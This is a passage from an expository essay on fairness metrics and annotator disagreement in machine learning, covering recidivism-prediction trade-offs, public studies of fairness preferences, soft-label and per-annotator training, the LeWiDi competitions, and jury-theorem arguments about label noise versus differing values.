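Better prediction reduces the conflict. If precision rose to 0.95 and the miss rate fell to 0.05, the false positive rates in the example would fall to 5% and 1.25%, and the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 3.75. But non-reoffenders in group A would still face four times the other group's risk of a mistaken flag, because with equal precision and equal miss rates the ratio depends only on the base rates.

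A program that made no errors would satisfy all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. This would require everyone with the same recorded features to behave the same way, so H(Y|X) in the loss identity would have to be zero. A larger model working from the same records can't lower H(Y|X). More informative records could, though it's hard to imagine records that would remove all uncertainty about what a person will do in the next two years.

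Even a perfect predictor would leave some disputes unresolved. If the predicted outcome occurs in 50% of group A and 20% of group B, the predictor would flag those shares, which violates demographic parity, the requirement to flag the same share of each group. It could meet that requirement only if it were made to misclassify some people. Chouldechova finds demographic parity hard to justify for predicting crime but well suited to hiring and admissions, so the right measure may depend on the decision.

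People can also disagree about which outcome the program should predict. Courts want to know about new crimes, but the data contain only those the authorities detect. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but the police catch every reoffender in group A and only two in five in group B. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 20%, as in the example. A program that predicted the records perfectly would miss the 300 reoffenders in group B who were not caught. More data of the same kind would only make it better at predicting whom the police catch.

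Philosophers haven't settled on a measure either. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) reports that calibration has remained the strongest candidate for a real requirement of fairness, but argues against that view, partly because each person belongs to many groups.

### What people call fair

None of this shows that the public is divided, and an early experiment found more agreement than the theory might suggest. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) recruited 100 American online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about skin cancer. Each worker saw up to 20 pairs of equally accurate algorithms and chose the more discriminatory one in each pair, based on their predictions for ten imaginary people and the true outcomes. A program picked each new pair to narrow down which of four fairness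 measures best explained the worker's choices.

Demographic parity fitted the choices of 80% of the workers in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. Srivastava and colleagues had expected people to care about error rates in the first and equal accuracy in the second. Demographic parity is also the easiest of the four measures to apply by eye, since it requires only counting predictions, not comparing them with outcomes. One participant wrote afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" The researchers found no significant differences by gender, race, age, education or politics, although 74% of the sample was liberal.

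Other studies have found different favourites:

- In *EARN Fairness* (2024), a small study in which people learned about the measures and discussed them, nobody put demographic parity first. Nine participants preferred measures that compare individuals, seven preferred measures for subgroups, and two preferred measures for whole groups.
- In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024), participants gave the most weight to equal accuracy across groups. For age and gender they gave almost none to calibration, the measure that has done best among philosophers.

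These studies differ in their scenarios, participants and the options they offered, so they can't show how much of the variation comes from real differences between people. In *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people in each of four countries the same questions. Participants chose among four fairness measures for hiring, an art award and an employee award. Country made more difference to their choices than gender or religion. In France, the most popular measure was selecting equal numbers from each group, whatever the groups' sizes. In Japan and the United States, it was equal opportunity, which means selecting the same share of the qualified people in each group. In China, it was equalised odds, which also requires selecting the same share of the unqualified people in each group.

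Many participants hadn't understood the measures. Only 1,533 of the 4,000 answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly, including just 241 in France, and the analysis of preferences covers only those 1,533. Sasaki and colleagues note that equal numbers may have won in France because it is the simplest measure to understand. When participants rated each measure separately, they accepted most as appropriate, so their differing first choices don't imply that they would reject a system built on someone else's first choice.

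Political disagreement shows up more clearly when researchers describe what an algorithm does instead of naming a measure. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one about hiring and one about bail. Some participants read about an algorithm that treated all groups equally, some about one that favoured historically marginalised people, and some about one that favoured the historically privileged. People of all kinds liked equal treatment and disliked favouring the privileged, but they split over favouring the marginalised, mainly by politics for hiring and by race for bail.

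These splits were small. The type of algorithm had an effect size (partial eta squared) of between 0.14 and 0.24, while its interaction with politics or race had an effect size of 0.02 to 0.03. Telling participants about past injustice in hiring or bail did not detectably change their ratings. Lima and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised, which is partly a question of fact. These studies support the claim that groups differ over measures, but people also agreed on a good deal, and their differences were rarely as stark as is mathematically possible.

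### Can one large model serve everyone?

Diaz and Madaio did not run an experiment. In a direct test, several groups would choose their own measures, and researchers would score models of increasing size on each one. The closest study so far may be by Dao-Sy and colleagues, who compared seven models with the preferences of 20 countries and found no relation between a model's size and how closely it matched those preferences. However, they used the same formula for every country.

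A defender of scale can agree that groups want different things and reply that a large model can answer each group differently. A model can infer what a user wants from their language, question and stated preferences, and Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that covering more groups needn't take much more capacity. If models can imitate particular groups well, which is a separate empirical question, this is a good reply for private advice, where two people with different values can ask whether to lend money to a brother and get different answers.

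Some decisions need a single policy because they bind everyone. A court, for example, can't run a separate bail policy for each theory of fairness. Somebody has to choose a rule for combining the groups' preferences. A model that understood every group perfectly could describe their conflict in more detail, but that wouldn't resolve it.

### Falling behind and getting worse

Diaz and Madaio also suggest that models may stop improving for some communities as datasets grow. Disagreement about metrics doesn't show this. One group may want short answers and another thorough ones, and a larger model could still be better than its predecessor at both.

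Evidence that models serve some groups worse than others is easy to find, but it usually concerns measures that everyone accepts. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took exam questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and reworded them in other dialects. Accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points on one benchmark, with especially steep drops for Singaporean and African American English. The right answers were the same in every dialect, so the models were serving some speakers badly, and no conflict of values was involved. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that, with the amount of data held constant, larger models widened the performance gap between some varieties of English. But a gap can widen while every group gains. If accuracy rises from 60% to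 90% for one group and from 50% to 70% for another, the gap doubles from 10 points to 20.

Diaz and Madaio also misdescribe the gains from scale as superlinear, which would mean that each extra document helps more than the one before. Power laws of the kind they discuss imply that each one helps less. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, training Chinchilla on ten times as much text would lower its predicted loss by 0.043 nats, and another tenfold increase by only 0.018. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-Scaling Laws*, analysed more than 400 models and found that gains can slow even more than the traditional laws predict, partly because large datasets contain much redundant text. Correcting the error strengthens the case against ever-larger datasets, since smaller gains are a weaker reason to accept the conflicts.

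People disagree about whether a smaller absolute harm makes up for a persistent inequality. In the worked example, the more accurate program cut the false positive rate from 20% to 5% in group A and from 5% to 1.25% in group B. People who count mistaken flags will see a large improvement for both groups, but those who compare the groups' risks will see that group A's is still four times group B's.

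## The case for training on the disagreement itself

A larger model can learn how many people would call a comment toxic, even though it can't settle which group is right. Perspectivists hold that disagreement between annotators is often information rather than error, so they would keep every annotator's judgment and train models to predict the spread. Training with more data and computation would then have a definite target again.

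### From noise to target

Dataset creators long treated disagreement as a sign of poor guidelines or careless work. Researchers later came to see it as a signal that could improve models (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025). Uma and colleagues published an extensive survey of the research in 2021. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement and called for evaluations that go beyond a single correct label. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that preserving disagreement is also an end in itself (in German, a *Selbstzweck*), because it records the variety of human values.

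Uma and colleagues also started a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements, in which organisers release datasets with the individual labels and score every team in the same way. The first, in 2021, used six datasets, but only one, on humour, was about a subjective question. The second dealt only with subjective questions, such as whether a post is misogynistic or offensive. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) calls training on aggregated labels "obviously inappropriate" for such questions. The organisers still used the F1 score against majority labels as one of their measures, but the 2025 edition dropped it.

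### Where the gradient stops

Training lowers the loss by changing a model's parameters in small steps. For a yes-or-no question, the model computes a number z, called the logit, and converts it into a probability:

q = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and q approaches 1 only as z grows without limit. If a share p of the annotators called the comment toxic, the soft-label cross-entropy loss is

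L = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as z rises, and each training step moves z in the opposite direction. Differentiating L with respect to q gives (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), and differentiating q with respect to z gives q(1 − q). Multiplying the two leaves

dL/dz = q − p

which is the prediction minus the target.

With a majority label of "toxic", p is 1 and the gradient is q − 1, which is negative however high q gets, so every step raises z. With a soft label of 0.6, the gradient is zero when q reaches 0.6, and z stops changing. If the model outputs 0.95, the majority label gives a gradient of −0.05, which raises the probability further, while the soft label gives +0.35, which lowers it.

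A developer can get the same result without computing any shares, by training on each annotator's label separately. Each of the six "toxic" labels gives a gradient of q − 1, and each of the four "not toxic" labels gives q. Their average is

[6(q − 1) + 4q]/10 = q − 0.6

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this for any number of possible labels. The two methods differ only in gradient noise. The gradient from one randomly drawn label has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for a 6-to-4 split and zero for a unanimous vote.

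A real network uses the same parameters for every comment, so it won't predict exactly 0.6 for each comment with that split. For a new comment, it has to estimate the share from similar training comments.

### What soft labels change in practice

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. The loss, measured against the full distribution of votes, was 0.728 when training on majority labels, 0.510 on soft labels, and 0.505 on one randomly drawn vote at a time for each image. The last two are statistically indistinguishable, as expected from the algebra. Accuracy rose slightly, from 85.7% with majority labels to about 87% with either alternative.

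Part of the gain came from making the model less certain. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, reached 0.626 without using the votes. But the votes also had to be matched to the right photographs. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the vote distributions among the photographs, accuracy fell to 12%.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared majority labels with soft labels on three datasets, using KL divergence, where lower is better. Annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another in one dataset, rated the politeness of emails in another, and sorted ambiguous photographs in the third.

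| Dataset | Annotators per item | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Photographs | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Soft labels reduced KL divergence by an average of about 20% across the three datasets in the table. Singh and colleagues report an average of 32%, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. Soft labels also made the models better at identifying the items that people disagree about, though not by much in absolute terms. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between the entropy of the model's output and that of the human labels rose from 0.13 to 0.28.

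More elaborate methods don't seem to be necessary. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, compared 14 training methods on six datasets, and soft labels and training on every individual label did best in most cases. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cautions that collecting new votes on an old dataset also corrects some of its majority labels, which alone can raise accuracy. After separating this effect from that of soft labels, the study found that soft labels helped mainly by bringing the model's confidence closer to people's on ambiguous images.

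Most of these experiments use blurry pictures and ambiguous sentences. The task closest to a value judgment is rating politeness, where soft labels brought the model's probabilities closer to people's without changing its accuracy.

### Predicting each annotator

A soft label doesn't record who gave which answer. Davani and colleagues kept that information in 2022 by giving a network one output head per annotator. The shared body of the network turns a comment into a list of numbers, and each head is a small final layer that turns those numbers into one annotator's probability of answering "toxic". The gradient from each label updates only the shared body and the head of the annotator who gave it. Averaging the heads' probabilities gives a predicted soft label. However, a new annotator has no head, and someone who has labelled only a few comments has a badly trained one.

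Gordon and colleagues (2022) turned predictions of individuals into decisions with a method called jury learning. The model predicts how particular annotators would label a comment, and whoever runs the system chooses the make-up of the jury whose predicted votes decide the outcome. The comment that everyone in the mocked group and one in five other people call toxic would get six expected "toxic" votes from a jury of ten with five members from the mocked group. With only one member from that group, a jury of ten would produce 2.8, and the verdict would flip without any change to the model. Jury learning doesn't settle which jury is right, but it makes the choice explicit. With majority labels, the people who recruit the annotators make the same choice, often without noticing.

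If traits such as age and race predicted people's answers well, a developer could simulate a jury without any labels from its members. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 147,297 labels from 2,614 Americans who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The researchers trained versions of the model on the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with an arbitrary number identifying the annotator; and all of these together.

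The four traits improved predictions a little, and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the number made no substantial difference. When the researchers tested the model on people whose labels it had never seen, neither the traits nor the number helped. In the first test, the traits had mainly helped with annotators whose combination of traits nobody else shared. If a dataset includes only one black woman over 60 with a doctorate, those traits are enough to identify her. The model had apparently learned the habits of particular people, not how their backgrounds affect their judgments.

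Groups may still differ in their opinions, since a group's average can differ from everyone else's even when membership is a poor guide to any one member's views. Other studies have found traits more useful, including one by Fleisig and colleagues in which traits predicted judgments better than identifying numbers did. But these results suggest that the way to predict a new person's judgments is to ask them to label some examples, not to fill in a form about themselves. Individual labels also helped predict the spread of ratings. In most of the five tasks, the model with identifying numbers predicted that spread almost as well on disputed texts as on undisputed ones.

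### The 2025 competition

The latest competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), had one task for predicting the distribution of labels for each item and another for predicting each annotator's own label. Its four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, whether two questions are paraphrases, and whether one sentence follows from another.

The organisers replaced the cross-entropy used in earlier editions with distances. For the irony labels, they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. If the actual shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and a model predicts 0.95 and 0.05, the distance is 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70. The sarcasm and paraphrase labels are ratings on a scale, so the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the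 predicted distribution into the actual one. Predicting a 5 when everyone answered 6 therefore gives a much smaller distance than predicting a 1. To score predictions for individual annotators, they used the error rate or the average distance from the person's actual rating.

Fifteen teams submitted predictions, and the same system came first overall in both tasks. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, built it from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model. They first trained the model on more than 40 other datasets in which people's answers vary or the outcome is uncertain, then on the competition's own data. To predict a person's label, they filled the prompt with that person's earlier labels (an average of 16 to 35, depending on the dataset) and took the model's probability for each possible answer. They averaged these probabilities over an item's annotators and used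 the result as the basis for the predicted distribution. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second with a similar approach. All of the top three teams built their distributions from predictions of individual annotators' labels.

The table compares the winning system with a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the training data. Lower numbers are better, and the measures differ between rows.

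| Dataset | Individual labels, winner | Individual labels, baseline | Distribution, winner | Distribution, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.289 | 0.316 | 0.422 | 0.518 |
| Sarcasm | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.746 | 1.17 |
| Paraphrase | 0.119 | 0.362 | 1.20 | 3.23 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.270 | 0.345 | 0.449 | 0.595 |

On irony, the winner got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, so even the best system had learned little about who finds what ironic. No other team did significantly better than the baseline on that dataset. The gains on the paraphrase and sentence-pair datasets are larger, but each has only four annotators and 50 test items, and a much smaller fine-tuned model beat the winner at predicting individuals' labels on both.

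Sorensen and Choi then removed parts of their system to see which ones mattered. When the prompt included only one of the annotator's earlier labels, the error on individual sarcasm ratings rose from 0.156 to 0.185, and on paraphrases from 0.119 to 0.216. Removing demographic information made no significant difference on three of the datasets and a slight one on irony, which agrees with what Orlikowski and colleagues found. The competition couldn't show whether any of the systems work for new people, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. None of the datasets involved toxicity, fairness or moral dilemmas.

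### More comments or more annotators?

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 labels. They could buy one label for each of 10,000 comments, ten for each of 1,000, or fifty for each of 200. Since individual labels and soft labels have the same expected gradient, all three plans aim at the same target, but they don't hit it with the same precision. If the developer draws N comments at random and K annotators for each, the variance of the average gradient is

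V/N + W/(NK)

V measures how much the comments differ from one another, and W how much annotators differ over a typical comment. The budget fixes NK, so the second term is the same under every plan. The first term shrinks as N grows, which favours one label on each of 10,000 comments, as long as finding new comments costs almost nothing.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments fit this reasoning, though they didn't test it directly. Increasing the votes per photograph from 5 to 50, on the same photographs, cut the loss by only 4% to 7%, depending on the training method. They didn't try using the extra votes to label new photographs instead. With five votes per photograph, soft labels did worse (a loss of 0.586) than the three methods that fed the model one vote at a time (0.556 to 0.565). Each comparison used only five runs.

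Testing a model takes many more annotators per item than training one. If 60% of the population would call a comment toxic, the share in a panel of five has a standard error of 0.22, so the panel can't reliably distinguish a 60/40 split from an 80/20 one. Even a perfect model that outputs 0.6 would be 0.17 away from the panel's share on average. With 50 annotators, the average gap would be below 0.06. A sensible plan is to collect one or two labels for each of many training comments and dozens for each comment in a small test set. Some overlap in the training set is still useful, because a developer with one label per comment has no easy way to spot careless work. To predict individuals, the developer also needs each annotator to label a few dozen comments, which favours using fewer annotators who each label more.

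### A small model and a thousand survey questions

Opinion polls are ready-made deep test sets, because thousands of people answer each question. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the distribution of Americans' answers to 70% of a set of 1,506 Pew Research Center survey questions on politics, religion and culture. Jo used a soft-label cross-entropy loss on the letters of the multiple-choice answers.

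Training on about a thousand questions brought a tiny model's answers closer to the spread of public opinion, even on questions it had never seen. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on those questions, and to 0.12 on the ones it had trained on. Jo also tried making the untrained model less certain by the same amount on every question, which reduced the distance to 0.17. More than half of the improvement could therefore come from the model becoming less certain, without learning anything about what Americans think.

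Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time, using a larger set of Pew surveys, and tested it on seven others. The model improved on nearly every combination, but the large gains came when the topics were related, such as training on politics or COVID-19 and testing on trust in institutions. Some of the smaller gains may again come from lower certainty, which would help on any topic.

Learning was harder when the model had to come up with answers itself. Jo compared the model's answers with those of 100 respondents on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. After training, the distance between the two sets of answers on new questions fell from about 0.74 to 0.67, on a different scale where 1 means no overlap. On a fifth of the new questions, none of the trained model's answers matched any respondent's.

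The training also had side effects. The model trained on opinion surveys did worse on a general-knowledge exam, and the one trained on *Family Feud* did better. When asked for a joke, the *Family Feud* model reliably gave the set-up and stopped before the punchline. It also ended about a third of its short stories early, probably because it had learned to give very short answers. These effects might be milder in a larger model, but Jo tested only one size.

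### Matching confidence to disagreement

Most people who use a language model see its words but not its probabilities. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two 8-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to write out a verdict, a reason and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. The confidence is supposed to match the share of annotators who agree with the verdict.

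The method has two stages. The first fine-tunes the model on examples, with weights that depend on how much the annotators agreed. When the model is learning the verdict, a unanimous item has three times the weight of a 6-to-4 item, but when it is learning to explain why people might disagree, the 6-to-4 item has five times the weight of the unanimous one. The second stage is reinforcement learning with a two-part reward. One part is 1 minus the gap between the model's confidence and the human share. For a comment that 60% of annotators called toxic, answering "toxic" with a confidence of 0.95 earns 0.65, while a confidence of 0.6 earns the full 1. The other part is another language model's score for the quality of the reasons.

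On offensive posts, the Qwen model's average gap from the human share was 0.196 after ordinary fine-tuning on majority labels and 0.160 after the full method. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 83.6%. Fine-tuning with reasons and confidence scores added to the training examples, but without the special weights or rewards, reduced the gap to 0.173. Across both models and all three tasks (sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness), this simpler change accounted for between 64% and 96% of the total improvement. Lu and colleagues didn't compare their method with plain soft-label training, so it isn't clear that its extra complexity is worthwhile. Each post had five annotators, so noise in the human shares probably accounts for some of the remaining gap.

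Some of what the models learned carried over to other tasks. After training on sarcasm only, the Qwen model's gap on offensive posts was 0.228, compared with 0.269 for the untrained model. But the correlation between its probabilities and the human shares fell from 0.58 to 0.53, so the model had become less overconfident without getting better at identifying which posts people find offensive.

### Whose spread, and what to do with it

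The spread of judgments is a definite target only after someone decides whose judgments to count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, shows how much an overall average can hide. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size prefer option A, and a model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. The model matches the overall 50/50 split exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. The survey recommends that anyone who claims to represent human disagreement state which population they mean and test the model against it.

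Xu and colleagues suggest recruiting annotators as a survey organisation would, by defining the target population and setting quotas for groups within it. Developers would still have to choose the population, and a global product has no obvious one. Outsiders often can't check that choice. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found that after 2022, developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their annotators were.

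A more practical obstacle is that few datasets keep individual labels. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public datasets of human preferences either have one annotator per item or publish only an aggregate. Singh and colleagues argue that this can change, since developers collect single labels because their training methods expect them. HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, at first included only the average of five annotators' scores but later added the individual ones. Still, several labels per item usually cost more than one, and Lu and colleagues limited their study to three yes-or-no tasks because so few suitable datasets exist.

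The most fundamental objection, as with Delphi, is that predicting opinion doesn't settle what to do. Perspectivists can answer that the prediction still leads to a better decision. A platform might decide to remove anything that more than 30% of readers would find toxic, because it considers hurting people worse than occasionally removing a joke. It can apply that rule, or change it later, only if its model has learned what share of readers would find a post toxic, not just the majority label. Training on labels can't supply the threshold, which is a value judgment. Xu and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do something similar to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions alongside it.

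That works less well for someone who wants moral advice. A doctor who asks whether to lie to a dying patient learns little from hearing that 55% of people would, and the 55% may be wrong. The best reasons on each side would help, but a soft label records only how people voted. In Lu and colleagues' training data, GPT-4o wrote the reasons after seeing the annotators' votes; the annotators gave none of them.

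## Are disagreeing annotators making mistakes or expressing different values?

When six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, a perspectivist would train a model to output 0.6. That makes sense if the other four read the comment carefully and didn't find it toxic. If they misread it or clicked the wrong button, the model learns to reproduce their mistakes.

The answer also determines how much scale can help. Random mistakes cancel out as a developer collects more labels, and a model trained on many noisy labels can become more accurate than the people who supplied them. More labels and better models only measure differences in values more exactly, without removing them.

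### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes on questions with two possible answers. It applies when one answer is correct whatever the voters think, and each voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing it. The voters must also be independent, so that one voter's being right is no evidence that another is. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

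Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of being right. In a panel of three, all three are wrong with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288. The majority is therefore wrong 35% of the time. Larger panels do much better:

| Annotators | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |

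The same arithmetic applies if nobody is making a mistake. If 60% of the population would call a comment toxic, a majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators gives the minority view 35% of the time, and a vote of 101 gives it about 2% of the time. The larger panel almost always identifies what most people think, but 40% of people still disagree. The votes look the same whether the minority is mistaken or has different values, so counting them can't distinguish the two.

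In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of a correct answer the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the correct answer can be a shared social fact, as long as it exists before the vote. So "does this comment break the forum's rule against slurs?" may have a correct answer even if "is this comment toxic?" doesn't. The encyclopedia adds that the real problem with political votes is often that the question is ambiguous. "Is this toxic?" is ambiguous too, because it could mean "does it offend you?", "would it offend most people?" or "does it break the rules?"

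Independence is also hard to achieve, even when annotators never speak to each other, because they share evidence, language and ways of thinking. Suppose each annotator judges a comment correctly with probability 0.7 when they can see enough of the conversation, but with probability 0.2 when a crucial earlier message is missing. If that message is missing for one comment in five, their average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote of 101 annotators gets only about 80% of comments right, because most annotators misjudge the comments with missing context. Adding annotators won't help, since more labels remove only the mistakes that people make independently.

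### Disagreement that follows beliefs

If annotators disagreed mostly out of carelessness, their disagreements wouldn't correlate with their opinions. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. Participants also answered questions about their attitudes to topics such as free speech, hate speech and race, along with three attention checks.

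Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-black posts as less offensive (r = −0.51) and less racist (r = −0.57). The scale accounts for about a third of the variation between people in the racism ratings. Participants who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm rated these posts as more racist (r = 0.53). Race made less difference, with black participants rating the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59. Correlations were weaker for the other posts. Traditional values correlated at 0.25 with finding the swearing offensive, and racist beliefs at only 0.09 with finding the African American English racist. When 173 people rated 571 posts in a set-up closer to ordinary labelling, those with more racist beliefs again gave anti-black posts milder ratings.

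Random slips would weaken these correlations, not create them. But disagreement that correlates with beliefs can also come from factual errors. The scale of racist beliefs includes denying that racial inequality exists, which is a factual claim, so some participants may have been consistently mistaken. An annotator can disagree with the majority because of a slip, a different reading of the question, a false belief or different values, and only the slips reliably average out.

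*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected so many ratings of each conversation that careless mistakes should hardly affect the majority. 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. The researchers removed 19 raters (15%) for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 still disagreed a great deal. Just over 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

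Safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Either the crowd's raters tended to miss the same problems, or the experts used a different threshold for "unsafe". The experts also define the guidelines for raters, so their labels may reflect company policy more than public opinion. If the experts are right, a thousand more raters from the same population would mostly repeat the crowd's mistakes.

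Some of the disagreement within the crowd may still be accidental. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rating as "unsafe" if the person answered "yes" to any of 16 questions. Someone who accidentally answered "yes" to 1% of the questions would rate about 15% of harmless conversations as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design.

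### Asking the same person twice

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that checking annotators against themselves is especially valuable on subjective tasks. It gives the example that people disagree about the best flavour of ice cream, but each person should name the same favourite tomorrow. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a way of separating stable opinions from inconsistency. They define a person's "primary label" as the label they would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

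Let f be the chance that an annotator departs from their primary label on a given occasion. On a yes-or-no question, two answers from the same person differ when exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-disagreement is

r = 2f(1 − f)

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a dataset of 1.8 million online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, with about 100,000 repeated labels. When 55% to 60% of annotators had called a comment toxic, people who labeled it twice contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. Solving for f gives about 0.18.

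The next step is to work back to the share of people whose primary label is "toxic", p*. The observed share, p, combines people who hold that view and report it with people who hold the opposite view and slip:

p = p*(1 − f) + (1 − p*)f, so p* = (p − f)/(1 − 2f)

For a 6-to-4 vote, p* is about 0.65, so removing inconsistency turns a 60/40 split into roughly 65/35, and most of the dissent remains. The entropy, which is the lowest loss a model can achieve, falls from 0.673 to about 0.64 nats.

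Gordon and colleagues then imagined a classifier that always outputs the majority label. It scores 100% against majority labels, but not against individual people's labels. The table shows its scores against everyone's raw labels and against the estimated primary labels. The last column shows the share of the shortfall from a perfect score that disappears when primary labels replace raw ones. The scores are accuracy, except for toxicity, which uses ROC AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random toxic example above a random non-toxic one, with ties counting half.

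| Task | Score against raw labels | Score against primary labels | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.697 | 0.734 | 12% |
| Credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% | 27% |
| Adult content | 79.1% | 79.5% | 2% |
| Objects in photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% | 10% |
| Meanings of words | 98.7% | 99.7% | 77% |

Annotators' own inconsistency explains most of the tiny disagreement about what a word means in a sentence, but little of the much larger disagreement about toxicity or adult content. These shares are rough because only the toxicity and adult-content datasets had repeated labels. For the others, Gordon and colleagues estimated inconsistency from how badly a statistical model fitted each person's labels. On adult content, this method gave an inconsistency rate of 23%, compared with 5% from repeated labels, so the 27% estimate for credibility may be too high.

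The toxicity figure may be too low, because on comments that the same person had labelled at least three times, the correction moved the ROC AUC only about a third of the way towards the score based on people's usual answers. But even if inconsistency explained three times as much of the shortfall as the table suggests, most of it would remain.

A real toxicity classifier scored 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against primary labels, just below the imaginary classifier's 0.734. Larger models still have room to improve, because the imaginary classifier outputs only yes or no, and a model that ranked comments by the share of people who would object to them would score above 0.734. The real classifier's flags were also less reliable. They matched the primary label 51% of the time, compared with 77% for the imaginary classifier's flags.

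An annotator can also change an answer without making a mistake. Gordon and colleagues point out that a fact-checker may notice different parts of an article on different days and find either verdict acceptable. People are also inconsistent on questions that have nothing to do with values. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), an annotator graded 232 images by how much cloud obscured the view, then graded them again three months later and changed 54% of the grades. Among images that received a visibility grade both times, 94% had grades at most one step apart. Fine distinctions can therefore create a lot of disagreement that coarser ones would avoid.

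### The case for better instructions

Having an annotator label the same item twice can't reveal a badly worded question, because someone who misunderstands it will probably misunderstand it again. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), for example, seven language models labelled the same 3,000 tweets under several task designs. Most gave nearly the same labels when they repeated a task, but the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across models and designs.

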